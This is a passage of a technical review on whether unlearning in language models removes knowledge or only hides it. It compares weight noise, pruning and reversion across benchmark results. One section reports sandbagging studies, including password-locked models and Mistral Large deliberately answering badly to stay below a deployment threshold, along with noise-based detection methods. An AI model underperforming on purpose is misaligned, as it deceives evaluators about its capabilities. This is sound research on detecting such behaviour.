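| Qwen2.5-14B, noise in MLP weights only | 0.002 | MMLU falls from 78.8% to 77.8% (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, noise in MLP weights only | 0.004 | MMLU falls to 74.0% (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | Safety score unchanged in over 90% of directions, with 99% confidence (Chen, Wei and colleagues) |
| The models in the study of hidden abilities | above 0.01 | Performance becomes incoherent (Tice and colleagues) |

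At a noise level of 0.004, the 14-billion-weight model keeps 94% of its original MMLU score, a loss well within the usual 20% cut-off. The safety result is a poor guide to the upper limit because it concerns responses to harmful requests, which a model may keep refusing after it has lost finer abilities. For models of 7 to 14 billion weights, the highest useful noise level is probably between 0.004 and 0.01. The one-billion-weight models common in work on TOFU should tolerate less.

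The flat part of the basin is partly due to the scoring. Chen, Wei and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, and they note that likelihood-based measures change smoothly instead. Within the basin, the wording of a model's answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct. Similarly, the probability of an unlearned answer could rise over several noise levels before any generated text changes.

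### Noise on models that hide abilities

Tice and colleagues developed the most complete noise protocol in order to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). They reasoned that noise should not substantially improve a model that already performs at its full ability. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt whatever suppresses performance before it damages the ability itself.

The noise level $\sigma$ ranged from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws at each nonzero level, giving 500 noisy versions of each model. These produce a single measurement, the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy of any noisy version divided by the accuracy without noise.

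Two of the models were password-locked, meaning that their developers had fine-tuned them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Other models were prompted to answer badly. Mistral Large had no such instruction, but while looking for its questions it found a developer's note saying that a model too good at arithmetic would not be deployed. Each model was compared with the same model given the password, an ordinary prompt or a note with the opposite incentive, respectively.

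| Model | How it hides the ability | Test | Ratio when hiding | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Password lock | WMDP | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Password lock | GSM8K | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | Developer's note | GSM8K | 1.52 | 1.08 |
| Phi-3-medium | Prompt | ARC | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | GSM8K | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | WMDP | 1.18 | 1.07 |

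(GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with free answers, and ARC of multiple-choice science questions.)

Across all the tests, models that were not hiding anything had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. A simple classifier given only the ratio distinguished them from models that were hiding something with 96% accuracy, including on models left out of its training. One sweep with a single draw exceeded the ordinary model's best ratio 82% of the time, and more draws kept helping, up to 100, the most that Tice and colleagues tried.

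Some of the large ratios may partly reflect guessing. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only if its accuracy started below 10%, far worse than guessing on questions that mostly have four options. Noise that only made the model guess would have given a ratio of at least 2.5. Guessing does not help on GSM8K, so the locked DeepSeek model's ratio of 5.00 is better evidence that an ability returned, although it has a standard error of 1.67.

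The noise levels for the locked models are also approximate. To save time, Tice and colleagues added noise to those models, and to Mistral Large, through LoRA adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Both thin matrices held random numbers and had rank $r = 8$, and the noise level $\sigma$ was converted using $\sigma_{\text{LoRA}} = \sqrt[4]{r}\,\sqrt{\sigma}$. With that formula, the entries of the product have a standard deviation of $8\sigma$ unless the software scales them down. However, the curves for adapter noise and direct noise largely overlapped in a check on Llama-3-8B, so the conversion may be about right in practice. An appendix also gives a different grid of noise levels for the locked Mistral model, from 0 to 0.001 in steps of 0.00005.

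A later test, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging. One team trained models to underperform and another tried to detect them. After the game ended, the researchers tried weight noise on two sandbagging models built from Llama-3.3-70B. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$) but smaller than the spread within each group, and the researchers judged the method unreliable. Models that were only prompted to underperform reached ratios of about 2. Training may hide an ability more robustly than a prompt does. A trained model that underperforms only slightly also has less room to improve, which would lower its ratio.

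### What carries over to unlearned models

The sweep over noise levels, the repeated random draws and the comparison with an unaffected model all apply directly to unlearning tests. The comparison is easier for unlearning, because on TOFU and MUSE the tester has both the original and the retrained model, whereas someone auditing for sandbagging rarely has a copy of the same model that doesn't sandbag.

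The improvement ratio cannot be compared across models because it depends on the score after unlearning. Complete recovery always gives a recovery fraction of 1, but the ratio would be 2.0 for the RMU model that went from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. It would be 4.2 for the NPO model in the small compression project, whose score fell from 0.881 to 0.209, and 52 for the "I don't know" model from the same project, whose score after unlearning was 0.017.

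The reason for expecting success may not transfer to unlearned models either. A password-locked model answers normally when given the password, so its weights still contain everything needed to produce the answer. Noise only has to break the mechanism that suppresses it. The Mistral Large transcripts fit this account. The model's wrong answers included reasoning about staying below the deployment threshold, while the two noisy versions that answered all 30 questions correctly never mentioned the note.

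An unlearned model has no known password that restores its answers. If the suppression hypothesis is right, the model still has a route to the answer, and noise might uncover that route if the effect of $\Delta$ is more easily disrupted. If the removal hypothesis is right, no such route remains. Recovery under noise in the unlearned model but not in the retrained control would therefore be strong evidence of suppression. A lack of recovery would be much weaker evidence of removal, because a change that suppresses an answer can be as robust to noise as the knowledge it suppresses.

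The chances of recovery probably differ between unlearning methods. Models trained to say "I don't know" are most like the locked models, since they have learned a response that masks the answer. Using activation patching, Lee and colleagues found that one such model's knowledge was almost intact on most types of question. NPO and reversed training make the answers themselves less likely through small changes spread over the whole network, and there is less reason to think noise would disrupt those changes first.

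### Random directions in activations

The closest thing to a noise test on an unlearned language model disturbed its activations rather than its weights, but weight noise also disturbs activations. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, adding a matrix $E$ of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output from $Wx$ to $Wx + Ex$, where $Ex$ is a random vector whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma\|x\|$.

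*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* compares such random pushes with a learned steering vector, the average difference between the activations of the original model and those of a copy that had unlearned the substitute forget set. In Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting this vector at three consecutive layers of the unlearned model, with a strength of 0.5 to 0.8 times the length of the activation, restored more than half of the lost performance on English questions. In Gemma2-9B, a stronger push across six layers restored about 90%. Random Gaussian directions, tested in the Qwen model at the same strength, produced only small and inconsistent gains, which the researchers attribute to large random perturbations partly diluting the unlearning signal.

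The comparison somewhat favours the learned direction, because the researchers tuned the strength and layers for it on the forget set, then reused those settings for the random directions. Even so, the random pushes had a far better chance of success than weight noise has. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.017 with the learned one. That is about 1,500 times the typical cosine between random noise and a given direction in the weights of an 8-billion-weight model.

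## Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas noise disturbs every weight a little. The effect of pruning on forgetting may therefore depend on how much of the weight change $\Delta$ lies in small weights. There is also more direct evidence about pruning than about noise, because two projects posted on LessWrong and one preprint report forget-set scores for pruned language models. Their results range from almost complete recovery to almost none. This is partly because they used different models and pruned them by different amounts, but the preprint also interprets one of its main scores backwards.

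### How magnitude pruning works

To prune a model to sparsity $s$, the tester takes these steps:

1. Choose the matrices to prune, usually all the attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings or the output layer.
2. Sort the weights by absolute value within a comparison group, which can be the whole network, one matrix or one row of a matrix.
3. Find the threshold below which a share $s$ of the group lies.
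4. Set every weight below the threshold to zero.
5. Score the model, then reload the unpruned weights before trying the next sparsity.

Nothing here is random, so one run at each sparsity is enough.

Ranking weights across the whole network instead of within each matrix can greatly change which ones are removed. Suppose half of a network's weights are in matrices with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other half are in matrices with a standard deviation of 0.005. At 20% sparsity, a separate threshold for each matrix removes 20% of the weights in every matrix. A single threshold for the whole network removes about 8% of the weights from the matrices with larger weights and 32% from those with smaller weights.

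*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the grouping matters when half the weights of LLaMA-7B are removed. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 5.68 (perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better). Magnitude pruning raised it to 17.29 with one threshold per layer, 13.41 with one per output neuron, and 8.86 with one per input. Reports of "50% magnitude pruning" can therefore describe very different amounts of damage.

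Some model families also tolerate pruning much better than others. Removing 20% of the weights raised the perplexity of OPT-13B from 10 to about 9,000 and that of Pythia-12B from 9 to about 200,000, while removing 50% raised that of LLaMA-2-13B only from 4.57 to 6.37. But 50% is still a lot for a smaller LLaMA model. It cut the MMLU score of LLaMA-2-7B from 52.1% to 32.1%, a relative loss of 38%, which is well above the usual 20% cut-off for utility loss.

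### Wanda and SparseGPT

Magnitude pruning does so much damage because it ranks weights by size without accounting for the size of the inputs they multiply. In language models with about 6 billion weights or more, a few of these inputs, called activations, are roughly 100 times as large as the rest. Magnitude pruning would remove a weight of 0.01 before a weight of 0.04. But if their inputs are 50 and 1, the smaller weight contributes 0.5 to the output and the larger one contributes 0.04.

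Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, would remove the 0.04 weight. It runs some ordinary text, called calibration data, through the model and scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input $j$ over all the calibration tokens. It then removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights feeding each output and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT, an earlier method, also uses calibration data, but it adjusts the surviving weights so that each layer's output on that text changes as little as possible. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT.

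A tester who uses either method has to choose the calibration text carefully. If it includes the forget set, Wanda will tend to keep the weights that are most active on that material, and SparseGPT will adjust the surviving weights to reproduce the unlearned model's behaviour on it. General web text is safer, and Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences of it. SparseGPT is a borderline case of a perturbation because it fits weights to data, although that data is the unlearned model's layer outputs and never answers.

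Pruning for speed usually requires a regular pattern that some graphics processors can exploit, such as two zeros in every four neighbouring weights (50% sparsity). Someone compressing a model for use is therefore more likely to remove half the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT than to remove 20% by magnitude, though removing 20% is still a useful test.

### Near-complete recovery in an 8-billion-weight model

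The largest recovery comes from a LessWrong project that unlearned a tenth of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B, then pruned all the linear layers with a single global threshold. The probability of the correct answer was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for the retrained model.

| Sparsity | GradDiff | RMU | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (unlearned, not pruned) | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.088 |
| 10% | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
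| 20% | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.333 |
| 30% | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.935 |

At 20% sparsity, the recovery fraction was 99% for GradDiff, 97% for RMU and 27% for SimNPO. At 30%, it was 94% for all three. Rounding the same models to 4 bits recovered less than pruning at 20%, with fractions of 67%, 63% and 13% respectively.

The highest scores are far too high to come from stock phrasing or a general loss of confidence. A model that gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.979 will produce the exact answer in about 81% of samples. The small rises at 10% sparsity are harder to interpret because the project reports no scores for a pruned retrained model. SimNPO, for example, rises from 0.088 to 0.112, which only takes it from just below the unpruned retrained model's score to just above it.

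Utility recovered too. GradDiff had cut it to 0.465, and pruning at 20% brought it back to 0.637, compared with 0.648 for the retrained model. A developer who compressed this model and checked only its general ability would think pruning had improved it.

These numbers are best treated as provisional. This was the author's first research project in AI safety, done as part of a short course, and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text that language models have written or edited. The post also lists 450 authors in TOFU and 900 questions in the forget set, but the benchmark has 200 authors, and Dorna and colleagues give 400 examples for the same forget set. That mistake may not affect the scores, but it is a reason to check the rest. The author has published the code and the trained models, so others could repeat the test.

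The scores at 30% sparsity most need checking, because the three methods work quite differently but their pruned models scored within 0.005 of one another. The simplest explanation is that pruning turned all three into nearly the same model, presumably the pruned original. Pruning the original model by mistake, instead of the unlearned ones, would also explain the close scores, but then the scores at 10% sparsity should have been high too.

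### Much less recovery in a 1-billion-weight model

The other LessWrong project, a small one on compressing Llama-3.2-1B, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its largest recovery under pruning was 42%, for NPO at 20% sparsity, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.49. Recovery was lower at sparsities above and below 20%. SimNPO and IdkDPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know", recovered at most 3% at any sparsity that left the model working. However, the author tested 15% and 20% sparsity only on NPO, so there are no results for the other two methods at the sparsity where NPO peaked.

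SimNPO is the only unlearning method that both projects tested with pruning. Their results are similar at 10% sparsity, where recovery was about 3% in the larger model and no higher in the smaller one. At 30% sparsity, recovery was 94% in the larger model but still at most 3% in the smaller one.

Model size may explain part of the gap. Sparsity of 50% or more destroyed the small model's utility under every unlearning method, so its utility may already have been poor at 30%, and the project's very lenient utility cut-off would not have caught this. The smaller unlearned models were also checkpoints that Dorna and colleagues had released, while the larger ones were trained for the project that used them, so the two SimNPO runs may have changed the weights by quite different amounts. Comparing the length of $\Delta$, relative to the length of the weights, in the two runs would quickly test this.

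As with the rounded model, 20 answers from the pruned NPO model contained none of the forgotten facts. This is consistent with the probability of 0.49 per token, at which sampling would produce a ten-token answer word for word less than once in a thousand attempts. Twenty questions are too few to rule out occasional leaks, though. If the model could again produce one forgotten fact in ten, 20 answers would still contain none of them 12% of the time.

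The project also tried singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into ranked directions so that the tester can drop the weakest. Dropping just 1% of the directions halved utility and gave a recovery of −26%, so removing the apparently least important part of a model does not always bring answers back.

### Results at 50% sparsity

*Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* covers more methods and benchmarks than either project, but its main results use only 50% sparsity. Besides GradDiff and NPO, it tests UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and SatImp, which focuses on forget-set examples that the model has not yet unlearned.

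The paper's main forget-set measure on TOFU is misleadingly named "Memorization", since a higher score means the model has forgotten more. For Llama-3.1-8B with a tenth of TOFU to forget, the original model scores 0.06 and the retrained model 0.72. After magnitude pruning, NPO's score rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The paper takes this to mean that the model "retains knowledge that should be forgotten", but the rise implies more forgetting. Utility fell from 0.47 to 0.31 at the same time, so the score probably rose because pruning damaged the model. The paper's appendix also wrongly describes lower scores as better forgetting.

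The table below uses the name "forgetting score" instead. All the rows are for a tenth of TOFU at 50% sparsity.

| Model and method | Pruning | Forgetting score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GradDiff | Magnitude | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| 8B, NPO | Magnitude | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| 8B, UNDIAL | Magnitude | 0.52 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.28 |
| 8B, UNDIAL | Wanda | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.71 |
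| 8B, SatImp | Wanda | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| 3B, GradDiff | Wanda | 0.62 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| 1B, GradDiff | Magnitude | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.01 |

The original models all have a utility of 0.70, so the usual cut-off is 0.56. GradDiff on the 8B model only just meets it, and its fall from 0.58 to 0.42 is a recovery of 31% with almost no change in utility. The 3B GradDiff model gives clearer evidence because its utility rose, so damage cannot easily explain its smaller recovery of 21%. UNDIAL's result depends on the pruning method. Magnitude pruning broke the model, while Wanda preserved most of its utility and recovered 17%. SatImp stayed above the cut-off under Wanda and recovered nothing.

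The 1B GradDiff model has a forgetting score of 0.96, far better than the retrained model's 0.65, but its utility is 0.01, so the model is broken. Nearly all the magnitude-pruned 1B models show the same pattern. One exception is NPO on a smaller forget set, but its three figures are identical to those for unpruned SatImp elsewhere in the table, so they may be a copying error.

The paper also plots an aggregate score, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and treats its decline at higher sparsity as evidence that pruning weakens unlearning. But a loss of utility alone can lower the score. For NPO, the drop from 0.57 to 0.45 at 50% magnitude pruning came entirely from lower utility.

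On WMDP, pruning raised forget-set accuracy but lowered utility. GradDiff's accuracy rose from 25% to 35% on the biology questions and from 27% to 36% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell from 43% to 35%. Damage alone should push accuracy toward the guessing rate of 25%, but these scores moved away from it. Still, the pruned model kept only 60% of the original's MMLU score. Only SatImp stayed within the cut-off, with its MMLU score falling from 54% to 47%, compared with the original's 58%. Its biology accuracy rose from 26% to 33%, a recovery of 18%.

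The MUSE results show the same pattern. On the news task, GradDiff's score for word-for-word recall of the forget set rose from 0.32 to 0.44, while its score for knowledge of the retain set fell from 0.46 to 0.35. On the Harry Potter task, SatImp's recall rose from 0.09 to 0.22, above the retrained model's 0.14. A general loss of ability should reduce recall, as 4-bit rounding did in the original model in the quantization study. GradDiff scored zero on all three Harry Potter measures before and after pruning, so that result provides no information about recovery.

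### Pruned after unlearning or before?

All of these readings assume that pruning came after unlearning, but the paper is inconsistent about the order. Unlearning came first in its opening example, where a forgotten name returned after pruning, and the discussion of the TOFU results also describes pruning unlearned models. However, the formal problem statement and the algorithm for the paper's own training method both start with a model that is already sparse.

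If the model was pruned before unlearning, pruning did not revive the unlearned answers, and the lower forgetting scores would mean only that unlearning worked less well on a sparse model. The retain loss could then also have repaired some of the damage from pruning, which would help explain why GradDiff's utility stayed so steady.

The paper argues that pruned weights cannot receive updates, so unlearning has fewer weights to change. This explanation fits only the second order, because it cannot explain why a model that has already finished unlearning would start to answer again. *Model sparsity can simplify machine unlearning* also suggests that pruning first can help. In its experiments, classifiers had to forget all the examples of one class, and approximate unlearning came closer to full retraining when the model was 95% sparse.

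In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used Wanda at 15% sparsity to prune 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had already unlearned WMDP biology by one of eight methods. Brief fine-tuning brought back far more of the unlearned knowledge than pruning did. However, the models that recovered more after pruning also tended to be more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, so a pruning test may give early warning of other weaknesses while using little compute.

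### Do the smallest weights carry the forgetting?

The 8B project compared the unlearned weights with the original ones to look for the cause. It measured what share of the weights that unlearning had changed most were also among the smallest 10% by absolute value. If large changes were equally likely everywhere, that share would be 10%. The table gives the actual share as a multiple of 10%.

| Matrices | GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
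|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down-projection | 7.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| MLP gate and up-projection | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Attention query, key and value | 2.9 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Attention output | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

In GradDiff's down-projection matrices, 76% of the most changed weights were in the tenth of weights that pruning removes first. The author takes this as support for the suppression hypothesis, reasoning that pruning deletes the change that hides the answers.

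The overlap does not predict which methods recover. RMU has the least overlap but recovered 97% at 20% sparsity, while SimNPO has much more overlap but recovered only 27%. The author points out that SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff and three to four times as much as RMU, so more of its change could survive pruning. That is plausible, but it means overlap alone explains little.

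The recovery at each pruning level does not fit this explanation well either. Pruning at 10% should already remove most of GradDiff's largest changes in the down-projection matrices, yet it recovered only 16%. Nearly all the recovery came between 10% and 20% pruning. The explanation would require the forgetting to persist until only a small part of $\Delta$ remained and then fall off quickly.

A more useful figure would be the share of the whole weight change that pruning removes. If $P_s$ is the set of weights pruned at sparsity $s$, that share is

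$$\text{lost}(s) = \frac{\sum_{i \in P_s} \Delta_i^2}{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

It equals $s$ when the size of the change is unrelated to the size of the weight. A tester with both models can calculate it without generating any answers and plot recovery against it.

The overlap might be partly due to rounding when weights are stored. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values shrinks from about 0.00012 near 0.02 to 0.000015 near 0.003. A change of 0.00002 is therefore lost when a weight of 0.02 is rounded, but survives in a weight of 0.003. If the project trained or saved its models in this format, many small changes to large weights would have vanished before pruning. Pruning the small weights would then remove much of the changes that remained. This would help explain why three different methods got almost the same score, though not why RMU's overlap is lower than the others'. Repeating the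 unlearning run and saving the weights in 32-bit precision would test the idea.

### Lost change or structured noise

Even where $\Delta$ lies in small weights, pruning does not restore the original values. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.00300 to 0.00303. Pruning sets it to zero, leaving it 100 times as far from its original value as unlearning did.

To separate the two effects, let $M$ be a mask that is 1 for every weight pruning keeps and 0 for every weight it removes, and let $\odot$ mean multiplying entry by entry. Then

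$$\theta_u \odot M = \theta_o \odot M + \Delta \odot M$$

The pruned unlearned model is the original model pruned with the same mask, plus the part of the unlearning change $\Delta$ that the mask keeps. Pruning therefore removes some of $\Delta$, but it also removes the original values of the same weights.

Recovery could occur because the model loses part of $\Delta$. The rest of $\Delta$ would then be too weak to hide the answers, and the original model would not need its small weights. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for quantization. The matching scores at 30% sparsity and GradDiff's restored utility both fit this explanation.

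Alternatively, pruning may act as structured noise. It moves a particular set of weights toward zero, which might break the mechanism that hides the answers without damaging the answers themselves. Where $\Delta$ lies would then matter much less, which would make it easier to understand RMU, whose largest changes mostly lie outside the smallest tenth of the weights.

Pruning changes the weights enough to matter. The next table shows the total distance that pruning moves them and the amount of Gaussian noise that would move them equally far, assuming the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02.

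| Sparsity | Distance, as a share of the weights' length | Equivalent noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 6.5% | 0.0013 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.0024 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.0053 |

In the 8B project, GradDiff changed each weight by about 0.000025 on average, so pruning at 20% moved the weights roughly 50 times as far as unlearning had. Noise of 0.002 barely harmed the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, so noise equivalent to 20% pruning should do little harm to a model of similar size. Noise equivalent to 50% pruning is in the range where serious harm starts.

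### Experiments that would decide between them

None of the three studies ran the comparisons that could separate lost change from structured noise. Each comparison starts with the unlearned model and the list of weights that pruning would remove:

- **Reset the same weights to their original values.** This removes exactly the same part of $\Delta$ as pruning does but leaves the original model's small weights in place. If the answers return, losing that part of $\Delta$ is enough to explain the recovery. If they stay hidden, the zeroing itself must matter.
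- **Prune random weights.** The number has to be much smaller, because random weights are larger on average. Removing a random 20% would move the weights by about 45% of their length and probably ruin the model. To match the 6.5% that magnitude pruning moves them at 20% sparsity, the tester should remove only about 0.4% of the weights at random. This removes almost none of $\Delta$, so recovery would favour the structured-noise explanation.
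- **Add Gaussian noise of the same total length.** One run should spread it over all the pruned matrices and another should confine it to the weights that pruning would remove. Neither run removes $\Delta$. If only the confined noise brings answers back, the small weights are important to the mechanism that hides them.

Pruning the original model with the same mask gives an upper limit on recovery for the whole forget set. If the pruned unlearned model reaches this limit and the surviving part of $\Delta$ makes no measurable difference, pruning has completely undone the forgetting.

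The reverse of this reset starts with the original model and adds only the part of $\Delta$ that lies in the small weights. If the resulting model forgets as well as the fully unlearned one, the changes to the small weights are enough to cause the forgetting.

The result may be mixed. For instance, if pruning recovers 99% and the reset recovers 60%, losing $\Delta$ explains much of the effect, but the disturbance from zeroing must contribute to the rest. The comparisons are most informative at 20% sparsity, where GradDiff and RMU recovered almost everything in the 8B project but SimNPO did not.

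## Moving the weights part of the way back to the original model

Reversion removes the same share of the weight change $\Delta$ from every weight without altering anything else. This makes it the most precise of the three perturbations, since Gaussian noise leaves almost all of $\Delta$ in place and pruning removes a share that depends on where the change lies. However, the shape of the recovery curve depends heavily on how the tester scores the model.

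### Running the test

The tester loads both models and computes $\theta_u - r\Delta$ for $r = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$, starting from the two saved models each time. The calculation should cover every weight that unlearning could have changed, including embeddings and normalisation weights. If the unlearning run trained a LoRA adapter, $\Delta$ is the product of the adapter's matrices, and multiplying that product by $1-r$ gives the same weights. As with pruning, one run at each value of $r$ is enough.

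The arithmetic needs 32-bit precision. Suppose both models are saved in bfloat16 and a weight differs between them by one bfloat16 step. No bfloat16 value lies between the two, so the rounded mixture stays at the unlearned value until $r = 0.5$ and then jumps to the original one. If most of $\Delta$ consists of such single steps, the curve will show a sharp threshold at 0.5 caused by rounding rather than forgetting.

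Testing a fine grid of $r$ values takes little time. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed unlearning and evaluation on TOFU with a one-billion-weight Llama model. One unlearning run took 10 minutes with GradDiff and 20 with NPO, but measuring extraction strength took 3 seconds. At that rate, scoring 21 values of $r$ takes about a minute.

Reversion moves the weights very little. Taking the NPO model with a weight change of length 1.07 all the way back to the original moves it only about a thirtieth as far as noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ does. The difference is that all of the movement is in the right direction. A tester can check how much of any other disturbance is really reversion by projecting it onto $\Delta$:

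$$r_{\text{eff}} = -\frac{(\theta_d - \theta_u)\cdot\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses a related measure for relearning, the fraction of the recovery movement's length that is parallel to the direction of erasure.

### Straight paths and loss barriers

Researchers studied straight lines between models long before anyone applied them to unlearning. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all the way along the line between their weights. A rise in the middle is a loss barrier. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines its height for two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ with similar losses as

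$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

Barriers are common between networks trained from different random starting weights. The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two networks may have learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model keep its neuron order, and Crisostomi notes that they are much more likely to be linearly connected. An unlearned model is fine-tuned from the original, so its utility should normally change smoothly as the weights move back. If utility collapses halfway, the first thing to suspect is mismatched files, then an unusually large $\Delta$.

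The formula doesn't work for the forget set, because unlearning is supposed to make the two models' losses different. If the forget loss is 0.1 for the original model and 4 for the unlearned one, the average is 2.05, and the formula gives a barrier of 1.95 even when the loss climbs steadily from one to the other. Cheng and Amiri instead compare each point with the straight line between the two endpoint losses. For a path between two unlearned models, they count it as a barrier if the retain loss rises above that line or if the forget loss drops below it, which means the forgotten material is coming back.

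### Forgetting appears after a threshold

Cheng and Amiri also followed the straight path from the original model to the unlearned one, which is the reversion test run backwards. They scored 16 evenly spaced points, including both ends, for models unlearned with reversed training, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. (Their $t$ is $1 - r$.)

A model could behave much like the original for a large part of the path and show strong forgetting only after the weights had moved past some threshold, so forgetting was not proportional to $t$. Cheng and Amiri do not give a value for this threshold. When the weights are moved back toward the original, almost all of the forgotten material can therefore return well before $r$ reaches 1.

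The measures also changed at different points. On MUSE, word-for-word recall of the forget set faded before the ability to answer questions about it. On TOFU, word overlap with the true answers fell earlier and more smoothly than the benchmark's forget quality score improved. Cheng and Amiri conclude that unlearning first stops a model from reproducing the text and only later affects the underlying knowledge. Moving back toward the original model reverses this order, so question answering should recover at a smaller $r$ than recall, and a tester who measures only recall would miss the start of the recovery.

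### A threshold can come from the output scale

None of this requires the network to change abruptly. Suppose a token in a forgotten answer has a probability $p$ of 0.03 in the unlearned model and 0.99 in the original. Its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are −3.48 and 4.60. Now suppose that reversion raises the log-odds by the same amount at every step:

| $r$ | Log-odds | Probability of the token | Probability of ten such tokens in a row |
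|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.48 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25 | −1.46 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 2.58 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The first quarter of the unlearning change, measured from the original model, lowers the token's probability by only 0.06, and the second quarter lowers it by 0.29. On a plot of probability, this looks like a threshold. The threshold would be even sharper if the model always picked the most likely token, because this token is certain to be picked at $r > 0.43$, where its log-odds are positive.

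The last column also reproduces the order in which the measures changed. At $r = 0.75$, the chance of producing a single correct token has barely fallen, while the chance of producing ten in a row has nearly halved. Reciting a passage needs a long run of correct tokens, while answering a question may need only two or three, so recall would fade first even if unlearning affected every token equally.

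TOFU's forget quality score also has a threshold. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a score in the unlearned and retrained models. With 400 questions for each model, a gap of 0.3 gives a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-16}$, a gap of 0.2 gives $2 \times 10^{-7}$, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.04 and a gap of 0.05 gives 0.70. If the gap closes steadily, forget quality stays near zero for most of the path and then rises sharply. It would then lag behind word overlap whatever happened inside the model.

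Cheng and Amiri may still be right about a deeper change. To check, a tester should plot the average log-odds of the tokens that carry the fact, beside the usual recovery fraction. A straight line means the threshold comes from the scale. If the log-odds stay flat and then climb steeply, the network itself responds unevenly to the change in weights. In the example, the straight line gives a probability of 0.56 at $r = 0.5$. A model that already had a probability of 0.93 at that point would be about 2 log-odds units above the line, and would be recovering the fact sooner than the scale alone can explain.

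Looking at individual questions also helps. If half of the answers return at $r = 0.2$ and the rest at $r = 0.8$, average recovery plateaus at 50% between those values, even though no individual answer is half recovered.

### Paths between unlearned and retrained models

Cheng and Amiri used the same straight-line method to test whether unlearning produces something like a retrained model. Of the methods they tested, only NPO gave a smooth path to the retrained model on the forget-set measures. Utility also stayed fairly stable along the path for most of the other methods, but not for reversed training, so a smooth utility curve is weak evidence that two models forget in the same way.

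Following earlier work on networks in general, Cheng and Amiri take smooth connection as a sign that two models rely on similar internal mechanisms. This seems reasonable for NPO but gives an odd result for reversed training, which has smooth paths to every other unlearning method on MUSE's forget-set measures. They infer that all the methods handle the forget set in a similar way. But reversed training often breaks the model, so nearby points on the path may be broken too and score close to zero on any forget set, which would be a simpler explanation for the smooth paths.

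Interpolating toward the retrained model can help identify where a forgotten answer comes from, which ordinary reversion toward the original model cannot do. If the answer appears halfway between the unlearned and retrained models, but neither model gives it alone, it probably comes from the unlearned model's weights, unless it is easy to guess.

One measure can also change smoothly while another swings widely. Along the interpolation path between two RMU models on the MUSE news task, forget-set and retain-set scores barely changed, but the privacy leakage score ranged from −100 to 100. This score reflects how easily an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data.

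### Barriers and distance in image classifiers

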